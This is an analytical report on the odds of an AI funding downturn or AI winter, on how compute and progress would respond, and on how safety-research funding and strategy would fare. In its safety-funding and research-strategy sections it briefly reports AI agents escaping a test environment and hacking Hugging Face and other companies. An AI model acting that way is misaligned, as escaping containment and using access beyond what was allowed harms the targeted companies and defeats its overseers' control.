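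The disillusionment scenario is an AI winter, while the realism scenario would bring a market fall at worst. The explosion scenario could also include a crash. Senator's example is the internet, whose "growing pains" included a 78% fall in the Nasdaq. AI could therefore transform the world and still ruin many of its investors.

### What forecasters have said

In 2023 Erich Grunewald, who worked on AI governance, estimated a 5% chance of an AI winter by 2030, defined as a fall of at least half in yearly global AI investment. Grunewald thought the most likely causes were scaling no longer working, models failing in situations unlike their training data, or developers running out of good data.

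This definition covers only funding, so it would count a downturn in which models kept improving. It has also become easier to meet because spending has grown fast. If the four hyperscalers spent half of what they planned for 2026, their spending would be only about 10% below its 2025 level. One of Grunewald's causes partly came true when pretraining stalled at OpenAI, but investment kept rising. The main danger now is that revenue won't cover the industry's debts, which was not on Grunewald's short list. On the same definition, 5% now looks too low.

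Traders on Polymarket, a betting site, gave a 6% chance on 10 October that the AI bubble would burst by the end of the year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026). That forecast covers only twelve weeks. If the risk stayed constant, the chance over a full year would be about 24%.

Economists and investors have mostly estimated whether AI shares are overpriced now, not when they will fall. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble*, reports the view of Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager and former finance professor who had said in January that there was no bubble. Lamont looks for four signs: high prices, a widespread belief that prices will keep rising, inflows of new money, and companies selling new shares. The last sign was missing in January, when American companies were buying back their own shares.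 But in the year to 12 November they issued a net $2.4 trillion in shares.

SpaceX, which listed in June, accounts for some $2.2 trillion of that, because Lamont's method counts its entire market value. Lamont puts the total at 3.1% of the value of the American market. Without SpaceX it would be about 0.25%, so the evidence that changed his mind comes largely from one company. He concedes that one company is not a wave, and he isn't sure whether firms are selling shares because prices are too high or because they need money for data centres. A successful Anthropic listing and hundreds of smaller ones would help make him certain. Anthropic's sale the next day was the largest ever, but its shares soon fell below the offer price.

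Fund managers have become more cautious too. In Bank of America's November survey, the share holding more technology stocks than their benchmark, minus the share holding fewer, dropped from 37% to 12%, the biggest monthly fall since June 2006.

The most widely reported figure is higher still, a 97% chance of an AI bubble (Grotteria and Othen, 2026, *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse*). *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that economists at London Business School and Cambridge used a language model to score about 468,000 articles on financial markets, from 170 years of The Economist, for signs of speculation. Three statistical models then turned the scores into probabilities. The same method gave 94% for the period before the dot-com crash.

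*AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (The Intellectualist, 2026) points out that the 97% is the top of a range. The researchers also found that financial journalists warn of crashes too often. The journalists' articles implied, on average, a 20% chance of a crash within six months, but crashes followed only 5.7% of the time. According to 中财网's *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026), the researchers compared the scores with 22 known bubbles in ten countries, and the signal appeared in 74% of bubble periods.

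That 74% doesn't show how often the signal appears when there is no bubble. Suppose markets are in a bubble 10% of the time, and the signal also appears in 10% of normal periods. A signal would then mean only a 45% chance of a bubble. The study's signal may be much more reliable than that, but 22 bubbles are too few to tell a 97% chance from an 80% one.

Other opinions are as far apart as the numbers. *Ekspert frygter stort kollaps* (Fruergaard, 2026), a Danish newspaper article, reports one economist's estimate of a 95% risk that the bubble will burst. *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Gary Gensler, who used to run the US Securities and Exchange Commission, as saying in November that AI was "already a bubble". Steve Hall of ISG, a firm that advises companies on adopting technology, called an AI winter a remote possibility in *We're not in an 'AI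 winter'* (Goldman, 2025), a year before the market fell. Gensler and Hall could both be right, because share prices can collapse without an AI winter.

### Why the past is a weak guide

AI has had one clear winter, or two if the 1970s count. Over the seventy years since the Dartmouth workshop, that is a rate of 1.4% or 2.9% a year, which implies a 4% or 8% chance of another in the next three years. But winters follow booms, and a boom is under way. If the booms of the 1960s and the 1980s both ended in winter, a common rule for small samples (add one imaginary boom that ended in winter and one that didn't) gives a 75% chance that this one will too, at some point. If only the 1980s boom did, the rule gives 50%.

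The same few events therefore support almost any estimate between 4% and 75%. Even the yearly rate is very uncertain, because one winter in seventy years is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as one every 13 years or as low as one every 2,800. The 1980s boom also depended on a small market and on government contracts, so even a precise rate from that period might not apply now.

Other technologies provide more cases. The investment firm GMO (2026) argues that railways, electricity, radio and the internet all went through euphoria, over-investment and then a severe market decline, and that AI is following the same path. GMO picked famous examples, which probably overstates how regular the pattern is. Its examples also concern share prices rather than use of the technology. Shares in the Radio Corporation of America lost more than 95% of their value between 1929 and 1932, but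 the proportion of American households with a radio rose from about 40% in 1930 to more than 80% in 1940.

The Nasdaq has fallen by more than 30% from a peak about once a decade, and that rate alone implies a roughly 26% chance of another such fall within three years. High share prices, heavy borrowing and slowing revenue growth justify an estimate nearer 50%. In about half of the cases where the Nasdaq falls that far, capital spending would probably fall steeply too, because most hyperscalers can no longer pay for their planned investment out of profits.

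These are rough odds for the period to the end of 2029:

- None of the four outcomes: 45%
- A funding downturn with continued progress: 25%
- A market fall only: 20%
- A capability slowdown while spending holds up: 5%
- An AI winter: 5%

These odds are a judgement, and they are sensitive to revenue. Someone who expects AI revenue to grow by 20% a quarter for two more years should at least halve the estimated chance of a funding downturn. The estimate for an AI winter is low because a winter would require customers as well as investors to lose interest, and there is little evidence that customers are doing so.

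### A spending freeze is not a compute freeze

Suppose the computing power of the chips sold each year has grown 2.5-fold a year, roughly as it has since 2024. If the latest year's sales are 1 unit, the year before had 0.4, the one before that 0.16, and so on. The installed stock is the sum of this series:

1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.67

If sales then stay flat, chip makers still add 1 unit in the next year, and the stock grows 1.6-fold, from 1.67 to 2.67. If sales halve, they add 0.5 units, and the stock grows 1.3-fold. The table continues the calculation, ignoring retired chips.

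| What happens to sales | Stock after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues at 2.5-fold | 2.5 times | 6.3 times | 15.6 times |
| Spending freezes, but each dollar buys 40% more computing power every year | 1.8 times | 3.0 times | 4.7 times |
| Sales of computing power freeze | 1.6 times | 2.2 times | 2.8 times |
| Sales of computing power halve, then stay there | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 1.9 times |

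Even if sales halved, the world's AI computing power would almost double in three years. But it would quickly fall behind where continued growth would have taken it. If sales just stopped growing, the world would have about two-thirds of the computing power it would otherwise have after one year, and less than a fifth after three. Companies in the 1980s could not rely on their existing hardware in the same way, because the Lisp machines they had already bought were falling behind ordinary workstations.

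The leading developers might do better than these averages. If some neoclouds went bankrupt, their chips would still work, and the new owners would probably rent them out cheaply to whoever had money. But owners might switch off chips that earned less than their electricity cost, so the stock would grow more slowly than in the table.

### How slower compute growth delays new abilities

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built the most explicit model of this question. Parker Whitfill is at MIT and Joel Becker at METR. They forecast METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time. They make three assumptions:

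- The time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by a factor for better methods.
- Better methods come from experiments, so they improve at a pace set by the compute available for experiments, not by the number of researchers.
- The time horizon and research compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025.

If training and experiments get fixed shares of research compute, this leads to a simple rule:

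growth of time horizon = e × (1 + r) × growth of research compute

Here e measures how strongly effective compute lengthens the time horizon, and r measures how strongly experiments improve methods. Compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates, so e × (1 + r) must be constant. If compute growth halves, the growth of the time horizon halves too. At OpenAI the two had grown at nearly the same rate, so the constant is close to 1.

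The researchers checked part of the theory on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models used the same methods but different amounts of compute. The time horizon rose with compute along nearly the same line in both families, although it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The researchers call the evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive.

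They then applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, as reported in the press, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Agents that complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and agents that complete them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after compute growth slows. When the researchers allowed for the levelling off in the largest models, the delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven.

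The rule also gives a rough estimate of how much a freeze in chip sales would slow progress. If a developer's research compute grew in step with the world's stock of chips, three years of flat sales would produce about as much progress as thirteen months of normal growth. Halved sales would produce about eight months' worth over the same period, and flat spending on steadily better chips about twenty.

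The forecast depends most on the assumption about how methods improve. In an earlier calculation, methods kept improving at their own pace when compute stopped growing, so progress halved. In the newer model, improving methods also depends on compute, so progress would eventually stop if compute stopped growing. The truth is probably in between. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model rules out AI improving its own methods fast enough to need no more chips. METR later found that Anthropic's progress had doubled, probably mostly because AI was doing research, which is evidence that research labour also affects progress.

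In a version of the model that includes human researchers, halving compute growth cuts the growth of the time horizon by 45% instead of 50%, assuming that OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. On the same figures, research labour would have to grow about tenfold a year to make up the loss. No company could hire that fast. AI agents might supply the labour, but they need chips too.

The measure is also in dispute. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data on 228 software tasks with different statistical models and criticises the standard plot. If a better method showed that the time horizon had not grown steadily, the rule would lose one of its three supports. The forecasts are therefore more useful for comparing scenarios than for predicting dates.

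### What survived the dot-com bust

The internet after 2000 is the best example of a funding downturn in which the technology kept improving. According to Duke University, more than half of all listed dot-com companies went bankrupt or disappeared, and roughly 300,000 technology workers lost their jobs within two years. American venture capital investment fell by about 80%, from around $105 billion in 2000 to $20 billion in 2003. The number of new computer science majors at American research universities also roughly halved between 2000 and 2007.

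Customers kept buying from Amazon through the dot-com crash. Its shares lost more than 90% of their value, but its sales rose from $2.8 billion in 2000 to $3.9 billion in 2002. The companies that did best afterwards had found a reliable way to make money from what they offered, and EconoFact gives Google's advertising and Microsoft's fees for business software as examples. Leading during the boom gave little protection, as Netscape found in web browsers. The same could happen to any of today's model developers, so an investor who correctly predicted that AI would thrive could still pick the wrong company.

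The telecoms builders left behind more than 80 million miles of optical fibre. Global Crossing, which had laid cables between continents, listed $22 billion of assets when it went bankrupt in January 2002. That August two Asian companies agreed to buy 61.5% of it for $250 million. Buyers like these could sell capacity for far less than it had cost to build, and the low prices helped make online video practical a few years later.

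An AI downturn would leave behind a mixture of short-lived and longer-lived assets. *AI's double bubble trouble*, from the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, cites an estimate by the analysts Azeem Azhar and Nathan Warren that about a third of AI capital spending goes into short-lived assets such as Nvidia's chips. The break-even calculation for the hyperscalers uses 60%, so the proportion is uncertain. The rest pays for longer-lived assets, including buildings, cooling systems and grid connections, which a new owner could later use with better chips.

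Trained models don't wear out either. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it after its developer closes, and it gets cheaper to run as chips improve. Access to a closed model is less secure, because a bankrupt developer's creditors could sell the model to a competitor or shut it down. Its customers would then have to switch to another model, which would be inconvenient but much easier than replacing an expert system whose only maintainer had left.

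## What would a downturn do to funding for AI safety research?

AI safety research aims to make AI systems do what people intend, test them for danger and limit the harm they can do. Outside the AI companies, it depends on a few donors who hold much of their wealth in technology shares, so a crash would eventually reduce their giving. After earlier crashes, though, foundation grants fell later and much less than share prices. Funding for government safety institutes depends more on politics than on markets. The worst case for the field is a downturn in which models keep improving, because companies and donors would have less money while the work stayed just as urgent.

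### Who pays in 2026

Most of the figures below come from the funders themselves, in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) and OpenAI's update on its foundation. The rest come from Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) and KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

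| Funder | Latest figure | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy | $351 million committed in 2025, over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Mostly Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.9 million in its 2025 round | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype |
| OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion in a year for four areas, one of which is "AI resilience" | Its stake in OpenAI |
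| Anthropic's founders | 80% of their equity, pledged to charity in general | Anthropic shares |
| UK AI Security Institute | £240 million from the 2025 Spending Review, plus £120 million in October 2026 | Taxes |
| US government's AI testing centre | $10 million a year | Congress |
| Universities | No total available | Government grants, foundations and companies |
| AI companies' own safety teams | Not published | Sales and investors |

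Coefficient Giving dominates grants for AI safety research outside the AI companies. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, as much as in all of 2025. If it cut its AI giving by 4%, the field would lose more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed in its 2025 round. This research is therefore in roughly the position of American AI around 1970, when ARPA's generous funding protected the field but also left it vulnerable to cuts by ARPA.

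The donor base is widening slowly. Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna in 2025, over twice as much as the year before, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. That figure covers all its causes, including global health.

Some funders make much smaller grants. EA Funds reports that its Long-Term Future Fund has made more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. It is now replacing that fund with a larger one for AI. People living on a single grant of this size have no reserves, so a delay of a few months can push them out of the field even if the funder recovers.

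The companies' spending on their own safety teams is the hardest part of the funding to measure. A developer with 300 safety researchers at $1 million each per year would spend $300 million a year before compute, so two or three such developers could together match Coefficient.

### How a fall in share prices reaches grants

Suppose a fund holds $1 billion, with 60% of it in AI-linked shares. If those shares halve and everything else keeps its value, the fund loses 30% and has $700 million left. The table shows how much the fund would give each year, in millions of dollars, under three spending rules. The figures leave out investment returns and the money that grants take out of the fund.

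| Year | 5% of current value | 5% of the average over three years | Fixed amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| First year after | 35 | 45 | 50 |
| Second year | 35 | 40 | 50 |
| Third year | 35 | 35 | 50 |

Averaging postpones the full cut until the third year and reduces the three-year loss from $45 million to $30 million. The fixed amount avoids any cut but drains the fund faster. At $50 million a year, $700 million lasts 14 years instead of 20.

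American foundations smoothed their giving in a similar way after the financial crisis. Their assets fell by about 17% in 2008, but they gave only about 2% less in 2009. US law helps steady their giving by requiring most private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year.

Open Philanthropy's available assets fell in 2022, when Meta's shares lost 64% of their value. By July they were down about 40% from the end of 2021, and the funder cut its planned grants to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell from $500 million to $350 million. That was still more than the $300 million it had given them in 2021, so the charities lost only growth they had been counting on. Tallinn's giving held up too. Ether, a cryptocurrency to which he had tied a minimum for his annual donations, fell by about two-thirds in 2022, but by his own accounts his grants rose from about $22 million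 in 2021 to $23 million in 2022 and $44 million in 2023.

A crash in AI shares could hit these donors harder. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Austin Chen, who runs the charity-funding site Manifund, suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) that both are heavily exposed to AI. Chen asked people with relevant knowledge how likely the leading developers were to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One replied that Anthropic's Claude had estimated 10%, but that their own guess would have been higher. Neither donor publishes a list of holdings, so outsiders cannot work out the real equivalent of the 60% in the example.

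Grants already awarded would soften the effects of a downturn for the first year or two. Coefficient's staff have recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their users, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Both groups could keep hiring for a while after a crash, but they would be in more danger later. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity, and if its next grant were a third smaller, it would have to dismiss recent hires.

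### The money that has not arrived yet

Coefficient is growing so fast mainly because it thinks AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years, and because it expects a wave of new donations and wants organisations to be ready to use them. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of $37–100 billion a year. Anthropic has now listed, but OpenAI has not and has just cut its fundraising target.

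Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' share prices. Redwood is a good example of such scrutiny, since it helped investigate OpenAI's agents after they hacked Hugging Face. The argument fits expected funding better than current funding. Redwood's grants come from a fortune made mostly in Facebook shares, and Meta's shares could do well or badly for reasons unrelated to Anthropic.

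The Anthropic pledges are so large that a lot of money would remain even after a crash. In January Fortune (2026) cited an estimate of $3.7 billion for each of the seven co-founders, which made their 80% pledge worth about $21 billion. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports an estimate that each owns about 1.8% of the company. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KQED gives for the listing, the same pledge is worth roughly $150 billion, or a little less because Anthropic has issued new shares. A fall of about 86% would return it to its January value.

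The founders have set no public timetable for their pledges, though, and they could give the money to any cause. Insiders usually have to wait about six months after a listing before they can sell, so much of this wealth probably can't become grants before the spring of 2027. If donors gave 5% of Berger's $40 billion to AI safety each year, safety groups would get $2 billion a year, twice what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. If the shares then halved in value, the same 5% would be $1 billion. Safety groups would still have more money than today, but those that had hired for the larger sum would struggle to pay their staff.

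The OpenAI Foundation's finances are tied to a single company, OpenAI. According to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*, the $1 billion is an early part of a $25 billion commitment. The foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion when the company restructured in October 2025. An 80% fall from that level would leave $26 billion, barely enough to cover the commitment, although OpenAI has since raised money at a higher valuation. The foundation also can't easily sell a large block of shares in a private company during a crash, when few investors are buying.

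### The failure of FTX

AI safety's nearest equivalent to a funding crash began when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and his colleagues had funded the FTX Future Fund, which started that February and aimed to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, in AI safety, pandemic prevention and related subjects. Its staff resigned the day before the bankruptcy and warned that the fund would be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised.

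Organisations that had already received their money were also at risk, because FTX's creditors could try to recover it. The charity group Effective Ventures later agreed to repay about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of making AI systems trustworthy, said it would return a $1.25 million grant.

Other funders could not fill the gap at once. Open Philanthropy invited affected groups to apply, but its own assets had shrunk and more people were asking for money, so it paused most new commitments in the same areas while it decided how selective to be. Outside money for safety became scarce just as the AI boom took off. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, less than three weeks after the bankruptcy.

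The collapse of FTX shows how quickly several funders can cut back at once. It also gives grantees a reason to care whether a multi-year grant is paid upfront or promised in yearly payments. FTX is a poor model for a stock market fall in one respect, because its collapse involved fraud, for which a court convicted Bankman-Fried. A funder whose shares have halved can still pay most of what it owes.

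### What companies do with their safety teams

When large technology companies cut costs in 2022 and 2023, some cut teams that worked on the harm their products might do. Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen people in September 2022. In March 2023, as part of a reduction of 10,000 jobs, Microsoft laid off the last seven members of its ethics and society team, which had about thirty members in 2020. Microsoft kept a separate office for responsible AI, and in the same months it was putting billions of dollars into OpenAI. These companies still had money for AI, but they cut work that brought in no revenue to protect work that might.

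Most of those teams worked on product design and fairness, so they are only a partial guide to what would happen to researchers who test models for deception or dangerous skills. OpenAI offers closer cases. After dissolving its team for controlling much smarter AI, it closed a team that advised on readiness for advanced AI in October 2024 and a small "mission alignment" team in February 2026. Its revenue was growing very fast throughout, so lack of money can't explain the closures. Disagreements over priorities and the departure of leaders explain them better. According to press reports in 2024, OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the first team's requests for chips, despite having pledged it a share of the company's computing power.

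That case suggests how a downturn would affect safety research inside a company. Safety researchers compete for compute with the teams that train new models and with paying customers, and a company that is losing money has more reason to favour the customers. Managers would probably protect misuse filters, tests that big customers ask for, and work that makes models follow instructions, since these help sales. Research on problems that might appear only in later models would be easier to cut.

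There is also evidence on the other side. Days after its shares fell below their offer price, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. But it could afford the move because the share sale had just brought in a lot of cash. No leading developer has yet had to choose between funding its safety team and staying in business.

### Government institutes and universities

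CAISI, the American centre that began as the AI Safety Institute, received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The four hyperscalers roughly tripled their capital spending over those years. Since the centre's budget didn't grow during the boom, a bust alone probably wouldn't reduce it much.

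Politics has mattered far more. The centre has changed its name twice, and in April 2026 it lost a new director within days of hiring him. ABC News reports that his replacement resigned after a few months, that the centre has stopped publishing its research, and that the White House has asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Some observers fear this will compromise the centre's findings, while others think it could bring more money. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), a House committee backed a bill in June authorising $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, he again said the true figure was close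 to $100 million. An accident is therefore more likely to change this budget than a market crash is.

Britain spends about eight times as much as the United States. That matches the £240 million settlement if the institute receives it evenly over four years, at £60 million a year. Computer Weekly reports that the government has since moved the institute from the science department to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. A body close to the prime minister can get money quickly but may suffer if the next prime minister has other interests.

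AI companies also fund some of the public work. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the institute's Alignment Project, a grant programme worth more than £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised a new biosecurity laboratory free use of their models worth up to £200 million, and the Treasury is providing £100 million in cash for the laboratory. A developer in difficulty could withdraw this kind of support even if ministers made no cuts.

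A recession would eventually affect public budgets as tax receipts fell. After the 2008 financial crisis, the British government froze its main science budget at £4.6 billion a year for four years from 2011, so inflation slowly reduced its value. The freeze began about two and a half years after the crisis, a longer delay than most of the spending rules in the earlier example would produce.

American universities face a cut whether or not AI shares fall. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that total federal research funding is due to decline in 2027. The pledged $5 billion is for using AI in science, not for studying whether AI is safe. Universities can't expect foundations to make up the difference, because every other group in difficulty would be applying to them too.

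### The case that safety funding would hold up

One argument that funding would survive a downturn is that donors have already sold shares. In February 2026 Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares at a valuation of $380 billion, according to Transformer. The money donors made from those sales is safe from any later fall in the share price. But even the full $6 billion was 1.6% of the company, and Anthropic's staff and founders still hold most of their wealth in its shares. The sales therefore protect the next year or two of grants, but not the expected wave of donations after that.

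Safety research is also small enough that donors could keep it going through a deep crash if they wanted to. Coefficient's $1 billion is about 0.14% of the $740 billion that the four hyperscalers planned to spend in 2026. But donors might not want to, because they compare grants with their own wealth and with other causes, not with hyperscaler spending.

The argument from costs is stronger. Coefficient says its main constraint is its staff's time and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that the American centre struggles to recruit experts who could earn much more in industry. A downturn would narrow that pay gap and leave experienced engineers looking for work.

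Compute would become cheaper too if failed neoclouds' chips were rented out at low prices. Suppose a safety group spends $6 million a year on staff and $4 million on compute, and its funder cuts its grant from $10 million to $8 million. If the price of compute halves, the group can buy the same amount for $2 million and keep all its staff.

A commenter on Chen's questions suggested another reason not to worry, that money for safety might be "worth much less" after a crash. If AI stopped improving, there would be more time to solve the same problems. But share prices could also collapse because competition passed AI's benefits to customers, or because interest rates rose, while models kept getting more capable. A safety group's money would then be at least as valuable as before the crash.

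### How the four kinds of downturn differ

The ranges below are rough guesses at the level of outside grants for AI safety two years into each kind of downturn, relative to 2026. They assume that no disaster changes donors' minds.

| Outcome | Outside grants | Company safety teams |
|---|---|---|
| Market fall only | Between 20% lower and somewhat higher | Little change |
| Funding downturn with continued progress | 20–50% lower | Cuts, mostly to long-term research |
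| Capability slowdown | 10–40% lower | Moves towards product reliability |
| AI winter | 50–80% lower | Deep cuts, and some teams close |

A market fall would mostly remove money that safety groups expect but have not yet received. Existing grants and averaging rules would cover the first year, and the Anthropic donations could still push total funding above its 2026 level. Groups that had already hired staff in expectation of future money would be most at risk.

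If funding fell while AI progress continued, donors would be poorer, developers would be cutting costs, and the British institute could lose its company contributions. The installed stock of chips would still be growing, so outside groups would keep getting new models to test. Cheaper staff and compute would offset some of the loss, which is why the upper figure is no higher than 50%. Anthropic's record sale gives it a cushion, so early cuts are more likely at OpenAI and its foundation.

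A capability slowdown would at first leave donors' wealth largely intact but change their beliefs. Coefficient says it is expanding partly because it expects powerful AI sooner than it used to, and Ransohoff, whose estimate EA Funds cites, expects much of the early spending from AI wealth to go towards making the arrival of powerful AI go well. If the best models barely improved for two years, some donors would reasonably return to global health or other causes. Others would stay. Coefficient, for example, considers most of its AI work worth doing even if powerful AI is a long way off. Obernolte would also find it harder to make the case in Congress for a $100 million centre.

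In an AI winter, donors would have less money and less interest in safety research. The field would need less money, because fewer dangerous models would be in development, but it would still need people who understood the subject when progress resumed. Epoch AI's three-year grant would fund it for the first half of a six-year winter. The researchers on $43,000 grants would have to find other work within months.

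## What should safety researchers do differently if AI slows?

Safety researchers should take on longer projects if AI models start improving more slowly. A fall in share prices or AI spending is not a good enough reason, because models may keep improving while safety groups lose staff. Even a real slowdown could end in a sudden jump, so some people would have to prepare for that.

### What extra time is worth

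If dangerous AI systems arrive later, research that takes years is more likely to finish first, and emergency plans for the next few years matter less. For example, if a slowdown cut the chance of such systems arriving within five years from 50% to 20%, a five-year research project would have an 80% chance of finishing before they arrive, up from 50%.

| Work | Chance that it pays off, before the slowdown | After the slowdown | Change |
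|---|---|---|---|
| Study that takes five years | 50% | 80% | 60% higher |
| Study that takes one year | 87% | 96% | 10% higher |
| Emergency plan that helps only if the systems arrive within five years | 50% | 20% | 60% lower |

In *Broad timelines* (2026), Toby Ord discusses writing another book, which would take about five years to have much influence. He sees a one-in-five chance AI will transform the world before then, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time. A commenter put the chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years at 50%, and thought most people should plan for that. At those odds, the book would keep only half its expected value.

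Extra time also lets the field grow. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a research group that studies AI's long-term effects, reports that the effective altruism movement, which supplies much of the field's money, has grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at that pace would multiply its resources two- to sixfold. Still, Forethought thinks experienced researchers working to stop AI systems from seizing power should probably plan for powerful AI to arrive early, because that is when they can reduce the risk most. It thinks donors should plan for a later arrival, because nobody can spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two.

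In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, estimates how much safety progress would justify a year's delay. He assumes that safe, very advanced AI would prevent most deaths and most other threats to humanity, so a delay means more deaths and longer exposure to those threats. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of some other catastrophe that ends humanity's future at about 0.1%. By his estimate, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get. He thinks researchers could easily achieve that each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades. But the risk falls only if they keep working during the delay.

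### When a downturn gives no extra time

Suppose 1,000 people work on AI safety with outside grants, and dangerous systems are five years away. They have 5,000 person-years to work with. If grants and staff fall by 30% after the first year, they have only 3,800, and those systems would have to arrive 1.7 years later to make up the loss. Making up for a 20% cut would take a one-year delay, and a 50% cut would take four years.

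If models keep improving at their old pace, there is no delay and the loss is permanent. The compute-based forecast by Whitfill and colleagues implies that three years of flat chip sales would delay progress by almost two years, roughly enough to offset a 30% cut. The delay would be shorter if AI agents keep speeding up research, as METR found they were doing at Anthropic.

A crash could even help the strongest developers. *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, suggests that companies with enough cash could buy compute for a fraction of its cost and perhaps speed up their research. The article still predicts that a crash would delay advanced AI overall, because most investors would pull back.

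Safety work is most valuable in the years shortly before dangerous systems arrive because, as AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues, researchers then have more powerful models to study and a clearer idea of what they are dealing with. A funding downturn in which models kept improving would remove safety researchers during those years.

*AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warned that a halt would force safety researchers to test their ideas on models like GPT-4 or weaker ones. This used to be a strong argument against slowing AI, but it is much weaker now because today's models already show behaviour that would take years to understand. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked into other companies.

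### Compute overhang

Some people think a slowdown only stores up progress for later. Their argument goes like this:

1. Something stops developers from training larger models, such as a law or a loss of investors.
2. Chip makers keep improving their chips, and researchers keep finding better methods.
3. The obstacle goes away.
4. Developers use several years' worth of extra compute and ideas at once, and AI abilities jump to roughly where they would have been.
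5. Safety researchers have had no intermediate models to learn from, so they meet dangerous systems with less preparation than steady progress would have given them.

The size of the jump depends heavily on the assumptions. A commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk* imagined Nvidia releasing three new generations of graphics cards during a three-year pause, each four times as good at running models, so that the same budget would buy 64 times as much computing power. Nvidia has taken two years or more per generation, which would limit the increase to eight times. If each dollar instead buys 40% more computing power every year, the increase over three years is 2.7 times.

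Chips that companies buy during a slowdown add to the overhang, and whoever finds a better method can use a large share of the world's AI computing power at once. If spending stays flat, that computing power still grows 4.7-fold in three years. If companies keep increasing their purchases at the present rate, it grows 15.6-fold, so the danger is greatest when models stall but spending keeps growing.

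*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* (Heninger, 2023) checked several hundred graphs of technical progress for overhangs, where an outside interruption is followed by rapid catching up, and found no good example. The closest match was the land speed record, which stalled in 1939 because of the war, then rose very quickly between 1963 and 1965, when drivers put jet engines into cars. Other buyers had paid to develop those engines. But AI is now one of the main markets for advanced chips, so a collapse in AI spending would slow chip development too.

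Heninger gives further reasons for doubt. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and investors and students leave a field that looks blocked. Investors can also be slow to return after a crash, as they were when the dot-com boom ended. AI Impacts adds that a huge training run goes better if the developer has recently done one a tenth of the size.

His search excluded technologies that stalled for internal reasons, and some of those did catch up. Optical fibre stopped improving for a while because the next generation needed three changes at once, then returned to its earlier trend. AlexNet's success in 2012 may be a similar case in AI. It combined a training method from the 1980s with graphics chips that had improved because video-game players paid for them. A capability slowdown could end the same way, if researchers found one missing idea when plenty of chips were already available.

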